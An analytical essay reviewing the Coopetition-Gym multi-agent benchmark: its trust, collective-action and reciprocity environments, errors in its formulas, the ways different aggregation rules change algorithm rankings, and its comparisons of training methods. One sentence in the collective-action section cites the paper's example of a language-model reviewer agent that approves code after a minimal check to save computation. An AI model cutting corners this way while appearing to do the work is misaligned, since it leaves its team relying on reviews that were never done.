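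By default, each agent can see its own row of the matrix, so it knows how much it depends on each of the others. Researchers can make the test harder by hiding this row, so that the agent has to work out these dependencies from experience. Pant and Yu kept the row visible throughout their study.

### Trust

Trust environments test whether an agent will give up an immediate gain to keep a partner's trust. Each agent has a trust score for every partner, from 0 to 1. After each step, the environment compares the partner's action with a baseline, the level of cooperation one would normally expect. It puts the difference through the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that turns any number into a signal between −1 and 1. The score then changes by one of two rules:

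- If the signal is positive, trust rises by 0.10 × signal × (1 − trust).
- If the signal is negative, trust falls by 0.30 × size of the signal × trust.

Suppose trust is 0.9 and the partner defects so badly that the signal is close to −1. Trust falls by 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27, to 0.63. If the partner then cooperates fully, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so trust takes 13 steps to return to 0.9.

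Pant and Yu describe trust as eroding three times faster than it builds. This is the ratio of the two rates, but the actual changes also depend on the current trust score, so their ratio is 3:1 only when trust is 0.5. At 0.9, a full defection lowers trust by 0.27 and full cooperation raises it by 0.01, a ratio of 27:1. At 0.25, the loss and the gain are equal, and below that, cooperation adds more than defection removes. A defection therefore removes more trust from a good relationship than from a bad one, where little trust remains.

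If an agent defected at every tenth step and otherwise cooperated fully, its partner's trust would settle into a cycle between about 0.59 and 0.84. If it alternated between defecting and cooperating fully, trust would stay between 0.19 and 0.27. An agent must do more than the baseline requires to build trust, because always doing exactly what it requires produces a signal of zero and trust never changes.

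The tanh function penalizes even small shortfalls heavily. A partner 3 units below the baseline produces a signal of −0.995. Pant and Yu's code example for TrustDilemma uses actions of 60 and 55. If the software puts such numbers into the formula unscaled, a partner that contributes 52 when the baseline is 55 loses almost as much trust as one that contributes nothing. The score would then mostly reflect how often a partner fell short and hardly reflect the size of the shortfalls.

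Trust matters because it changes payoffs. In their report on trust, Pant and Yu add the following term for each partner:

0.20 × trust × (partner's action − baseline) × own action

If an agent contributes 10 and its partner exceeds the baseline by 2, the term is worth 3.6 when trust is 0.9 and about 2.5 when trust is 0.63. If the partner falls short by 2, the term is negative, and a more trusting agent loses more. An agent therefore does best by cooperating more when a partner it trusts exceeds the baseline and less when that partner starts to fall short.

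The report's update rule penalizes violations more than Coopetition-Gym's does. A violation also creates reputation damage, which fades by 3% per step and slows the rebuilding of trust. With the report's typical values, the same defection at a trust level of 0.9 takes 23 cooperative steps to repair instead of 13. Violations also lower trust further when an agent depends more on its partner. If it depended on the partner as heavily as Sony did on Samsung, a defection would lower its trust from 0.9 to 0.51. Coopetition-Gym's printed rule leaves out both effects, although its software keeps a separate reputation score that follows trust more slowly.

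In Pant and Yu's formula, reputation damage only slows the recovery of trust, although they say it limits how far trust can recover. Their simulations are consistent with the formula. Across 78,125 combinations of settings, the median level of trust after 35 cooperative steps was 111% of its level before the violation.

TrustDilemma is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents choose a degree of cooperation and each has a trust score for the other. RecoveryRace begins after a crisis, and its two agents have 150 steps to repair the relationship. A failing agent in TrustDilemma takes small gains from cheating and loses reward over many later steps as a result. A failing agent in RecoveryRace might give up because the first cooperative steps bring so little in return. Because runs have a set length, an agent can also gain by defecting in the last few steps, so a high return doesn't rule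 out some betrayal.

### Collective action

Collective-action environments test whether an agent contributes to a shared output when all of its effort is deducted from its own payoff. In the standard version, four agents each choose an effort from 0 to 50. Together they produce 25 × (total effort)^0.7, which they split equally, and each agent's payoff is its share minus its own effort.

One more unit of effort raises the group's output by 17.5 / (total effort)^0.3. The agent who makes the effort receives a quarter of this, or 4.375 / (total effort)^0.3. A selfish agent keeps adding effort as long as its share exceeds the cost of 1, so it stops when (total effort)^0.3 = 4.375. Total effort is then 4.375^(1/0.3), or about 137, which is 34 per agent if they share the work equally. Each agent then earns about 161. If all four contributed the maximum of 50, each would earn about 205.

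When all four contribute 50, each receives a payoff of 205.0. If one stops contributing, its payoff rises by 3.5 to 208.5, while the payoff of each of the other three falls by 46.5 to 158.5. An agent could therefore fail this test for a very small gain.

The condition for stopping depends only on the group's total, so the total of 137 can come from many different splits. If two agents contribute 50 each, one contributes 37 and one contributes nothing, no agent can gain by changing its effort. The free rider earns about 196 and the two hardest workers about 146 each, but the average is still 161. An average return can't distinguish this group from one in which everybody contributes about 34, so a researcher who wants to find free riders has to look at individual efforts.

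Pant and Yu give the selfish effort as about 3.53 per agent, which doesn't follow from their constants. Their formula for effort per agent, (25 × 0.7 / 4)^(1/0.3), equals 137, far above the maximum of 50. The formula comes from their report on collective action, where the last step of the proof omits the division by the number of agents, so the result they present as each member's effort is actually the group's total.

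The report's example has a similar problem. For a six-person software team, it evaluates 3.5^3.33 as 0.62, but the correct value is about 65. This is again a total, equal to almost 11 per person on a scale that ends at 10. Six selfish people would therefore all work as hard as they could, so this team has no free-riding problem.

The error matters if anyone uses 3.53 as a reference policy. Four agents that each contributed 3.53 would earn only about 36 each. A purely selfish algorithm that learned to contribute 34 would seem almost ten times as cooperative as the reference and earn more than four times as much.

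The problem gets much harder as the group grows. With the same constants, selfish effort falls from 34 per agent in a group of four to 13 in a group of five and 6 in a group of six. In a group of 25, the whole group's effort would be about 0.3. ApacheProject, which represents the volunteers behind the Apache web server, has 8, 15 or 25 agents by default, depending on the phase of the project. Pant and Yu reduced the number to five for their study, which probably made free-riding much less of a problem.

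Some environments add a loyalty term to the payoff. An agent's loyalty score is its average effort over recent steps as a fraction of the maximum, so an agent that keeps contributing 50 has a score of 1. The term is:

loyalty × (0.8 × teammates' average payoff + 0.3 × own effort)

The first part rewards a loyal agent when its teammates do well, and the second offsets some of the payoff it loses through effort. If all four agents are fully loyal and each contributes 50, the term raises each payoff by 179, to 384. An agent that has contributed nothing for long enough to lose its loyalty gets only the 208.5 from free-riding. Even in the first step, before its loyalty has fallen, it would get only 335.

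Adding loyalty to the reward largely removes the dilemma. Each agent does best by contributing the maximum once loyalty scores are above about 0.11, and even an agent that contributes the selfish amount of 34 has a score of 0.68. The version in Pant and Yu's earlier report is even stronger because it uses the sum of teammates' payoffs instead of the average.

The reward configuration therefore determines whether agents face a collective-action problem. The private reward leaves out the loyalty term, so agents are still tempted to free-ride. The cooperative reward removes that temptation because every agent benefits from the whole group's gain. A high score under the cooperative reward shows that agents can find a good joint strategy, but it doesn't show that they can resist the temptation to free-ride.

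TeamProduction uses the basic game. In CoalitionFormation, six agents can join or leave a group over 150 steps, so a member can also avoid contributing by leaving. Pant and Yu illustrate this failure to contribute with five language-model agents that write software together, where the one reviewing the code approves it after a minimal check to save computation. The whole system gets credit if the software works, but only the reviewer spends computation on a careful review.

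### Reciprocity

Reciprocity environments test whether an agent adjusts to what its partner has recently done, which includes forgiving a partner that starts to cooperate again.

Pant and Yu start by comparing the partner's current action with the average of its last five actions. They put the difference through tanh, so the response to an extreme action stays within limits. They then multiply the result by the agent's trust in the partner and by two factors that grow with dependence:

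trust × (1 + 0.6 × D_ij) × D_ij × tanh(partner's action − its five-step average)

Suppose A trusts B at 0.8 and depends on it at 0.5. The factor multiplying the tanh is 0.8 × 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.52. If B has contributed 50 at every step and now drops to 40, the difference is −10, the tanh is practically −1, and A's payoff falls by 0.52. Payoffs are in the hundreds, so this drop may be too small to affect what algorithms learn.

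If B stays at 40, its five-step average falls as well, so the difference shrinks from −10 to −8, −6, −4 and −2, then reaches zero at the sixth step and stays there. If B later goes back to 50, A receives a bonus for five steps that is as large as the earlier penalty. The term measures changes in behaviour, so it is zero both for a partner that has always defected and for one that has always cooperated. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, would defect against B for as long as B defected.

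The penalty also falls on A, the agent that B let down. B loses nothing through this term unless A cuts its contribution, which would lower B's payoff in the same way. A's current action doesn't appear in A's own term, so the formula doesn't directly reward A for reciprocating. A has to learn that withdrawing cooperation can change B's behaviour. The payoff term in the trust report does contain the agent's own action, so the agent has an immediate reason to respond.

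When A's trust in B is low, the trust factor limits how much B's actions change A's payoff. If that trust were 0.1, the same drop would lower A's payoff by only 0.065, and a generous act would raise it by just as little. An agent that has lost a partner's trust therefore can't make up for it with a few kind acts. Pant and Yu compare this to staff who stay guarded with a helpful analyst because earlier software projects went badly.

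Agents can forgive because their memory is short. In the report on reciprocity, Pant and Yu simulated 15,625 combinations of settings. Agents punished defection in all of them, and in 87.9%, after an isolated defection, they returned to normal cooperation within twice the length of their memory. The agents were built to follow the reciprocity rule, so the result shows how the rule behaves but not whether a learning algorithm would discover it.

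Coopetition-Gym includes direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity and graduated sanctions. ReciprocalDilemma tests direct reciprocity with two equal partners, while GiftExchange has an employer and a worker with unequal bargaining power. The employer might offer more than the minimum wage in the hope of extra effort, and the worker then decides whether to make it.

Each of the four agents in IndirectReciprocity has a public score that rises when it helps and falls when it doesn't, a mechanism biologists call image scoring. An agent may help a stranger because others will see this and help it later. An agent that remembers only its own encounters would fail here, even if it had learned to do well in ReciprocalDilemma.

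GraduatedSanction applies growing penalties to six agents who share a common resource for 200 steps. The penalty in the basic reciprocity formula fades while a partner keeps defecting, so GraduatedSanction needs a record of repeated offences in addition to the five-step average.

An agent can fail these tests by always cooperating, which invites exploitation, or by never forgiving, which can turn a single bad step into a lasting conflict. Another agent might defect for a while and then return to its old level of cooperation, because the formula counts the return as generosity.

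Payoffs in the reciprocity class also contain interdependence and trust terms. Pant and Yu write that the class combines all four mechanisms, but their formula for the total has no loyalty term. An agent's return therefore reflects at least three of the four social problems.

### The twenty environments

The table lists every environment with the number of agents and steps that Pant and Yu used in their study.

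| Class | Environment | Agents | Steps | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | PartnerHoldUp | 2 | 100 | Partners with unequal power |
| | PlatformEcosystem | 5 | 100 | A platform and four developers |
| | DynamicPartnerSelection | 4 | 100 | Choosing partners by reputation |
| | SynergySearch | 2 | 100 | Unknown gains from working together |
| | RenaultNissan | 2 | 60 | An alliance of carmakers |
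| Trust | TrustDilemma | 2 | 100 | A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with trust |
| | RecoveryRace | 2 | 150 | Rebuilding trust after a crisis |
| | SLCD | 2 | 40 | The Samsung–Sony joint venture |
| | CooperativeNegotiation | 2 | 100 | Negotiation over many rounds |
| | ReputationMarket | 5 | 100 | Traders with public scores |
| Collective action | TeamProduction | 4 | 100 | Basic free-riding |
| | LoyaltyTeam | 4 | 100 | Free-riding with loyalty |
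| | CoalitionFormation | 6 | 150 | A group that members can join or leave |
| | ApacheProject | 5 | 60 | An open-source project |
| | PublicGoods | 4 | 100 | Shared benefits with punishment |
| Reciprocity | ReciprocalDilemma | 2 | 100 | Direct reciprocity between equals |
| | GiftExchange | 2 | 100 | An employer and a worker |
| | IndirectReciprocity | 4 | 150 | Helping others to earn a good reputation |
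| | GraduatedSanction | 6 | 200 | A shared resource with growing penalties |
| | AppleAppStore | 3 | 66 | A phone platform and its app developers |

Pant and Yu's summary table gives ReputationMarket two agents instead of five. More importantly, the table and the accompanying text disagree about how to classify two company partnerships. The table puts Samsung–Sony under trust and Renault–Nissan under interdependence. The text puts Samsung–Sony under interdependence and Renault–Nissan under trust, which matches the topics of the reports in which Pant and Yu developed the two examples. A researcher who recalculates the class averages has to choose one version, and the choice changes one of the five results in each of these two classes.

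## How can one overall ranking hide differences between classes?

An overall ranking needs a rule for combining scores from different classes, and the choice of rule can change the order. The simplest rule is to average the returns. In Coopetition-Gym, averaging makes the ranking depend almost entirely on the collective action class, because returns in that class are roughly ten times as large as in the others.

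### Averaging returns

Pant and Yu publish each algorithm's mean return in each class under the integrated reward. The table gives returns in thousands for the six algorithms with the highest average over the four classes. ISAC and FCP use independent learning, and the other four use centralised training. The number in parentheses is the algorithm's rank in that class among 15 trained algorithms. The ranks leave out a sixteenth, MeanFieldAC, which needs at least three agents and so can't run in nine of the twenty environments. The last two columns and the ranks are calculated from the published means.

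| Algorithm | Interdependence | Trust | Collective action | Reciprocity | Mean return | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAC | 65.4 (3) | 65.5 (1) | 1,272.3 (1) | 122.3 (2) | 381 | 1.75 |
| MASAC | 39.7 (8) | 54.8 (4) | 1,193.7 (2) | 85.6 (9) | 343 | 5.75 |
| COMA | 69.6 (1) | 58.6 (2) | 804.4 (3) | 126.1 (1) | 265 | 1.75 |
| FCP | 46.3 (7) | 40.8 (10) | 751.4 (4) | 97.2 (5) | 234 | 6.5 |
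| VDN | 63.9 (4) | 49.2 (5) | 666.6 (5) | 106.5 (4) | 222 | 4.5 |
| QMIX | 68.4 (2) | 57.2 (3) | 607.8 (6) | 118.4 (3) | 213 | 3.5 |

Ranking the algorithms by mean return gives the same order as the collective-action column. MASAC comes second overall, although seven algorithms beat it in interdependence and eight in reciprocity. QMIX comes sixth overall but is in the top three in every class except collective action.

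Most of ISAC's total return comes from one environment, ApacheProject. Its return there is 5.54 million, about 87% of its total over the five collective-action environments and about 73% of its total over the whole suite. In TeamProduction, which also tests free-riding, its return is about 91,000. ISAC's return per step is roughly 100 times as high in ApacheProject as in TeamProduction. The size of a return depends on the units and constants that the designers chose. It also depends on group size, because the integrated reward adds a weighted payoff for every partner. The difference therefore doesn't mean that free-riding in an open-source project is 100 times as important.

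The overall ranking depends on the units used for returns. Dividing all the collective-action returns by ten doesn't change which algorithm does better in any environment, but the overall order becomes ISAC, COMA, QMIX, MASAC, VDN, FCP. MASAC drops from second to fourth, and QMIX rises from sixth to third. Without the collective-action class, COMA is slightly ahead of ISAC (84,800 against 84,400), and MASAC's average of about 60,000 is lower than that of tit-for-tat, which doesn't learn.

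Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the tested systems are candidates. When raw scores are averaged, a task with very large numbers can determine the ranking regardless of the other tasks. They add that even when tasks have similar scales, an average rewards progress more on tasks where points are easier to gain.

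Failed training runs also make mean scores hard to compare. Under the integrated reward, three algorithms (MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG) diverged in all 13 runs in ApacheProject, meaning their calculations broke down and produced no usable score. Pant and Yu exclude such runs from their rankings, but a mean that leaves out ApacheProject isn't comparable with one that includes it. Without that environment, ISAC's collective-action mean would fall from 1.27 million to about 206,000.

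### Averaging ranks

Replacing returns with ranks removes the problem of units. ISAC and COMA then tie at 1.75, QMIX rises to third, and MASAC falls to fifth.

The tie between ISAC and COMA depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison. Removing QMIX moves ISAC from third to second in interdependence and improves its mean rank to 1.5. COMA stays at 1.75 because it beats QMIX in every class, so ISAC leads. Removing MASAC instead moves COMA from third to second in collective action, and COMA leads by 1.5 to 1.75. Neither removal changes ISAC's or COMA's returns. A developer could therefore change the winner by deciding whether to include an algorithm that is not expected to win.

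Social-choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, call the property that fails here independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the order of two candidates to depend only on how the voters rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no voting rule can have this property and also meet some other basic requirements. Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem for benchmarks with at least three tasks and three systems. No method that uses only each task's ranking can do all of the following:

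- accept every possible combination of rankings;
- place one system above another whenever every task does;
- prevent any single task from deciding the whole order;
- keep the order of two systems unchanged when other systems join or leave.

Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. Four tasks rank three systems in the order A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A and B each win 10 pairwise comparisons across the nine tasks, so they tie. A fourth system, D, is added without changing the order of the first three on any task. B beats D on all nine tasks, but A beats D on only six, so B now leads by 19 wins to 16. (The paper's printed figure for A corresponds to 17 wins, which doesn't change the result.) HELM, a widely used benchmark for language models, ranks systems by their pairwise win rates.

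Average returns don't have this weakness, since removing QMIX doesn't change ISAC's returns, but they depend on the choice of units. Switching from returns to ranks removes the dependence on units but makes each algorithm's result depend on which others are included.

Ranks also don't show the size of a lead. COMA beats QMIX by 1.7% in interdependence, while ISAC beats COMA by 58% and two places in collective action. A lead as small as COMA's can easily disappear. In another comparison, Pant and Yu name QMIX as the best centralised algorithm in interdependence, with a mean of 69,630. If COMA came second in interdependence, its mean rank would be 2, and ISAC would win outright.

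Pant and Yu also write that ISAC is "the only algorithm in the top three" in every class. But by their own class means, COMA is in the top three in every class too, ranking first, second, third and first. If MeanFieldAC is included, ISAC drops to fourth in interdependence, and COMA becomes the only algorithm in the top three in every class. MeanFieldAC averages 69,623 over the two interdependence environments where it can run, 10 more than COMA averages over all five.

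### Scaling scores before averaging

Another approach keeps the size of each lead but puts the scores on a common scale. Pant and Yu compare each return with that of a reference policy, a calculated strategy that involves no training:

gap = (algorithm's return − reference return) / size of the reference return × 100%

Percentage gains over a baseline work well for comparing results across collective action environments. Pant and Yu report that ISAC beats the constant-action policy that is best for the group by 0.6% to 1.3% in each of the five environments. When results are expressed as percentages, ApacheProject has no more weight than TeamProduction.

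The method assumes that the reference policies are equally hard to beat in every class. ISAC's mean returns are almost identical in interdependence (65,364) and trust (65,496), but the reference policies average about 23,000 in interdependence and 62,000 in trust. ISAC's gap is therefore about +180% in interdependence and +6% in trust. It could have learned equally well in both classes and have a larger gap in interdependence only because the reference there is weaker.

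For collective action, ISAC's gap depends heavily on which reference is used. Compared with the selfish equilibrium, the gap is about +1,500%, which would dominate an average just as the raw returns did. Compared with the policy that is best for the group, it is about −2%. This second gap may actually be positive, because Pant and Yu's table of class means gives the group-best policy an average of 1,295,480, but their results for the five environments average 1,260,179, which is less than ISAC earned. The selfish reference may also be too low if the software uses Pant and Yu's mistaken figure of 3.53 for selfish effort.

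The scale can also come from the tested systems. AgentBench, a benchmark for language-model agents, divides each score by the average score on that task, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023). Doing the same with the class means of the six algorithms in the table gives ISAC 1.22, COMA 1.08, QMIX 1.00, MASAC 0.95, VDN 0.93 and FCP 0.82. This treats the classes more evenly and still counts ISAC's large lead in collective action. But the scale depends on which systems are tested, so adding or removing one can change the order of the others.

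### Nash averaging

Both averages and ranks depend on how many similar tasks a benchmark contains. If the designers added several near-copies of TrustDilemma, agents that do well in it would gain in any simple average. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging to prevent this.

The method treats the table of scores as a game between two imaginary players. One chooses a mix of agents to maximize the score, and the other chooses a mix of tasks to minimize it. The method finds the Nash equilibrium and, if there are several, picks the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Each agent's rating is its average score, weighted by the task player's mix.

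Balduzzi and colleagues show the effect of copying an agent with an example in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Adding a copy of C makes B look best under a simple average, because B now has two opponents it usually beats. Nash averaging splits C's weight of one third between the two copies, so all the agents remain tied. Copying tasks doesn't affect Nash averaging's results either.

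This property would be useful for a suite organised by class, since nobody can say how many environments a class such as trust should have. But the result depends heavily on the scale of the scores. When applied to the class means of the 15 trained algorithms, Nash averaging gives 62% of the weight to interdependence, 38% to trust and none to the other two classes. The task player minimises scores, so it gives no weight to the classes with large returns. ISAC and COMA tie, MASAC comes seventh, and the class that decided the ordinary average has no influence. If the scores of the six leading algorithms are first scaled as in AgentBench, the weights become 78% for reciprocity and 22% for trust.

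Lanctot and colleagues found the same behaviour in larger benchmarks. With raw scores from 54 Atari games, Nash averaging would put all its weight on a skiing game, where every agent has a large negative score. With rescaled scores, it used only four games and ranked four of the eight agents joint first. When the researchers added human players and an agent that acts at random, it again used four games, but only one of them was from the first set. In AgentBench, it gave 86.5% of the weight to web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 wasn't first, and GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5.

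Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. The weights can jump after a small change in the data, and users lose control over which tasks matter. The method also can't detect a difference between two environments unless that difference affects the tested agents. *Deviation Ratings* (2025), which presents a newer rating method, notes that one extension of Nash averaging to games with more than two players doesn't guarantee protection against copies.

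### Voting

Lanctot and colleagues prefer to let every task vote. Each task ranks the agents by its own measure, and a voting rule combines the rankings, so the scores never need a common scale. An evaluator can then choose a rule by the properties it guarantees. They emphasise the following three:

- Condorcet consistency: an agent that beats every other agent on more tasks than it loses wins overall.
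- Clone consistency: adding near-duplicates of an agent doesn't change the ranking.
- Population consistency: if two separate sets of tasks have the same winner, that agent also wins when the sets are combined.

Population consistency matters for class-level reporting because without it an agent could win in every class and still lose overall. But no deterministic rule can be both population-consistent and Condorcet-consistent, meaning that an agent that beats every other agent head-to-head always wins. Lanctot and colleagues therefore favour maximal lotteries, a rule that has both properties and can split the win among several agents by giving each a probability.

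If each of Coopetition-Gym's four classes gets one vote, ISAC and COMA each win at least three votes against every other trained algorithm in the comparison, and they tie 2–2 with each other. Removing QMIX or MASAC doesn't change the tie, because it depends only on ISAC's and COMA's own scores. Pairwise voting therefore avoids the manipulation that affects average ranks, but it leaves the two algorithms tied and doesn't account for the size of ISAC's 58% lead in collective action.

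The choice of voting rule affects some agents' rankings more than others. In the Atari data, all nine rules put Rainbow first. A3C, which works differently from the other seven agents, ranked anywhere from second to fifth because it won many games but did less well in others. An agent whose rank varies with the voting rule may therefore be strong mainly in particular tasks. A class-level breakdown would show this directly.

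Lanctot and colleagues also tested voting rules on 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which alliances form and break. They used most of the games to rank the players and then predicted the results of the rest. Copeland's method, a pairwise rule, made significantly fewer errors than the Elo ratings used in chess, while the Borda count, which adds up ranks, made significantly more. The choice of rule can therefore make a ranking less accurate in mixed-motive settings too.

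### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt tested whether a benchmark can contain very different tasks and still produce a stable overall ranking. They measured diversity by how much the ranking of systems differs between tasks, from 0 if all the rankings are the same to 1 if they look random. They measured sensitivity by how far changes that shouldn't matter can move systems in the overall ranking. Adding weak models is an example of such a change given in *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), the software that accompanies this work.

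A study of seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks found that the more diverse benchmarks were also less stable. None achieved a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between a benchmark that repeats one task, which is perfectly stable, and one that ranks at random.

By their measure, Coopetition-Gym's four classes have a diversity of about 0.41 for the six algorithms in the table. The classes disagree enough for the choice of rule to affect the order, as the examples above show. With so few algorithms, the figure is only a rough guide.

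If all classes ranked the systems in the same order, an overall ranking would be stable and separate results would add little. As the classes diverge, separate results become more informative and the overall ranking becomes less reliable. No aggregation method can remove this disagreement, because any single ranking leaves some of it out.

### The case for finer reporting

Breaking down results helps people predict how a system will perform in a particular situation, for which an average over many situations may be a poor guide. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It was wrong for 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing the system only on lighter-skinned faces would have raised its score without improving it.

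A breakdown can also show that two systems complement each other. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system that was better overall at breast-cancer screening than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six found. Those missed cancers are a reason to use both, though someone who saw only the overall ranking might replace the radiologists.

They also point out that a simple average hides a judgement about how much each task matters. In BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, understanding sports counts as much as causal reasoning. Weighting Coopetition-Gym's four classes equally is the same kind of judgement.

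In 2019, DeepMind researchers released bsuite, a set of small single-agent reinforcement learning experiments. They labelled each experiment with the abilities it tests, such as memory, exploration and credit assignment (working out which earlier action led to a reward), and scored each ability separately. Coopetition-Gym applies a similar idea to social problems, and Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 benchmark compares language models under separate cooperation mechanisms. Government bodies have also taken an interest in how evaluators report results, and AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results.

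Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that labelling the features of each test case takes work, and that smaller groups of results are more likely to show chance differences. They recommend large and varied sets of test cases, corrections for making many comparisons and, where possible, choosing the important features in advance. Coopetition-Gym follows the last recommendation, since its classes come from earlier theory. But each class has only five environments, so one unusual environment can determine a class average, as ApacheProject does in collective action. Scoring each class separately keeps ApacheProject from affecting the other three classes, but the collective action score still mostly describes that one environment.

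### The case for a single number

The main argument against reporting results by class is that a user often has to choose one system, and four rankings with different winners don't settle which one. Burnell and colleagues accept that overall scores give information "at a glance" and make comparisons simple. If researchers publish only separate results, readers will probably combine them anyway, perhaps less carefully than the researchers would have.

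A single number also makes selective quotation harder. COMA's developers could use the class results to advertise first place in interdependence and reciprocity, and ISAC's could do the same for trust and collective action. Reporting by class also gives each algorithm more chances to come first by luck. If 15 algorithms were equally good and the winner of each class were random, each algorithm would have a 7% chance of leading one overall ranking but a 24% chance of leading at least one of four classes. Balduzzi and colleagues warned in 2018 that the growing number of benchmarks and environments was already making cherry-picking, deliberate or accidental, more likely.

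This protection works only if the benchmark's designers fix the formula before they see the results. Otherwise, developers can choose the formula that favors their own algorithm. MASAC's developers could quote average returns and claim second place, while QMIX's could quote average ranks and claim third. If the results for each class are published, readers can at least recalculate the ranking and see how much it depends on the formula.

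Class results can also help with the stronger objection, that users need to choose one system, because users can weight the classes according to the intended task. With scores scaled as in AgentBench, COMA leads ISAC by 0.07 in interdependence and 0.04 in reciprocity, while ISAC leads by 0.13 in trust and 0.53 in collective action. For a task that involves only interdependence and collective action, COMA would be the better choice only if collective action had less than about 12% of the weight. A user who knows little about the task could reasonably choose ISAC, because its leads far outweigh its small deficits. That user would also have good reason to avoid MASAC, even though it ranks second by average returns.

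## What appears when learning algorithms are compared class by class?

In Coopetition-Gym, the best independent learner earned more than the best centrally trained algorithm in the trust and collective action classes, and less in interdependence and reciprocity. The difference in reciprocity could be due to chance. This split may be of limited use for choosing a training method because it depends on a single independent algorithm, ISAC. Without ISAC, centralised training leads in all four classes.

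### The experiment

Because MeanFieldAC can't run with only two agents, Coopetition-Gym has 311 usable pairings of a learning algorithm with an environment. Pant and Yu trained each pairing under all three reward configurations, using seven random seeds for each, which determine the initial network and the random choices during training. That makes 311 × 3 × 7 = 6,531 runs, most of them up to a million steps long. For the main comparison, some pairings have three more seeds, for a total of ten.

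Every algorithm also has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as how far the network changes at each update. Where they could, Pant and Yu took these from the papers that introduced the algorithms, and they kept them the same for all environments and seeds. This prevents researchers from tuning a favoured algorithm more carefully than the others, but it handicaps any algorithm whose usual settings suit other kinds of task.

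The fixed training length also affects the ranking. On ApacheProject under the private reward, two centralised algorithms, MADDPG and MATD3, averaged about 210,000 after 600,000 steps and about 643,000 after a million steps. They were still improving quickly, so the ranking partly reflects how fast each algorithm learns.

### The gaps

For each class, Pant and Yu took the independent learner and the centrally trained algorithm with the highest average return under the integrated reward. The gap is the independent learner's return minus the centrally trained algorithm's, as a percentage of the latter, so a positive gap means the independent learner is ahead. Returns in the table are in thousands. Of the last two columns, one is calculated from the returns shown here and the other from the longer list of class means in the previous section.

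| Class | ISAC | Best centralised | Published gap | 95% interval | Gap from these returns | Gap from class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | 65.6 | 69.6 (QMIX) | −4.8% | −6.7 to −2.8 | −5.9% | −6.1% |
| Trust | 65.4 | 60.8 (COMA) | +7.7% | +2.8 to +13.1 | +7.5% | +11.8% |
| Collective action | 1,272.5 | 1,138.2 (MASAC) | +11.8% | +6.6 to +19.4 | +11.8% | +6.6% |
| Reciprocity | 122.2 | 125.8 (COMA) | −2.9% | −6.8 to +1.5 | −2.9% | −3.1% |

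The published interdependence gap doesn't match the returns printed beside it. ISAC's lead is larger in trust in one set of returns and larger in collective action in the other. For each class, the same side is ahead in every version, so the direction of each gap is more reliable than its size.

Pant and Yu calculated the intervals with a bootstrap. They drew training results at random from each environment, allowing repeats, recalculated the gap, and repeated this 10,000 times. Each interval contains the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps, so it accounts for chance variation in training but not for the choice of environments. Three of the intervals exclude zero, but the one for reciprocity does not, and Pant and Yu treat the centralised lead there as a hypothesis that needs testing with more seeds.

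Pant and Yu also report standardised effects below 0.2 in every class. A standardised effect is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Tight variation would make the effects larger, so it can't explain the low values, as Pant and Yu suggest it does. The spread here includes differences between environments. In collective action, where ApacheProject supplies most of the class mean, the spread is about 2.2 million, so a difference of 134,000 gives an effect of only 0.06. The choice of environment therefore affects the return far more than the choice between the two algorithms does, but the small effect doesn't show whether the algorithms differ much within one environment.

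Centralised training leads in all five interdependence environments, and independent learning leads in four of the five collective-action environments. Results for trust and reciprocity are more mixed, so the average lead of 7.7% may not apply to a particular trust problem.

The collective-action figure has a further weakness because it leaves out MASAC runs that broke down during training. Of the 140 MASAC runs in that class, 14 broke down under the integrated reward, on average after 83% of their training. Before breaking down, their returns were more than five times as high as those of the stable runs.

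### Do changing relationships explain the split?

Pant and Yu suggest that central critics struggle where agents' actions change the relationship between them. In an interdependence environment, where payoffs depend only on the current actions, a critic with full information can learn the value of each combination of actions. In a trust environment, the level of trust shifts as the agents learn, so the critic has to keep revising its estimates. They suggest that an independent learner avoids this problem because it learns only from its own reward.

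Reciprocity is hard to reconcile with this account. In that class, payoffs depend on partners' last five actions and on trust scores that change during play. Actions therefore change the relationship there too, yet the centralised algorithm does slightly better. Pant and Yu address this by calling reciprocity's record "history-encoded" and the trust and loyalty scores "action-mutable". But a loyalty score is an average of an agent's recent efforts, so it is also a record of past actions. It is hard to see why a critic would work with one running average and not the other.

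An earlier section of the same paper, which describes the algorithms, divides the classes differently. There, Pant and Yu write that independent learning matches or beats centralised training in trust and reciprocity, while centralised training has its expected advantage in interdependence and collective action. To explain this, they suggest that centralised training disrupts cooperation based on reciprocity, which independent learners discover step by step. The later section swaps collective action and reciprocity. The published returns support the later version for collective action but do not settle which version is right for reciprocity. Since Pant and Yu could explain either pattern, the fit between their explanation and the results is weak evidence for it.

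Another problem with the explanation is that ISAC has critics too. Each ISAC agent learns to predict its return from its own observations, and those predictions go out of date when trust changes, just as a central critic's do. But a central critic also receives the other agents' observations, which should help it track the changes.

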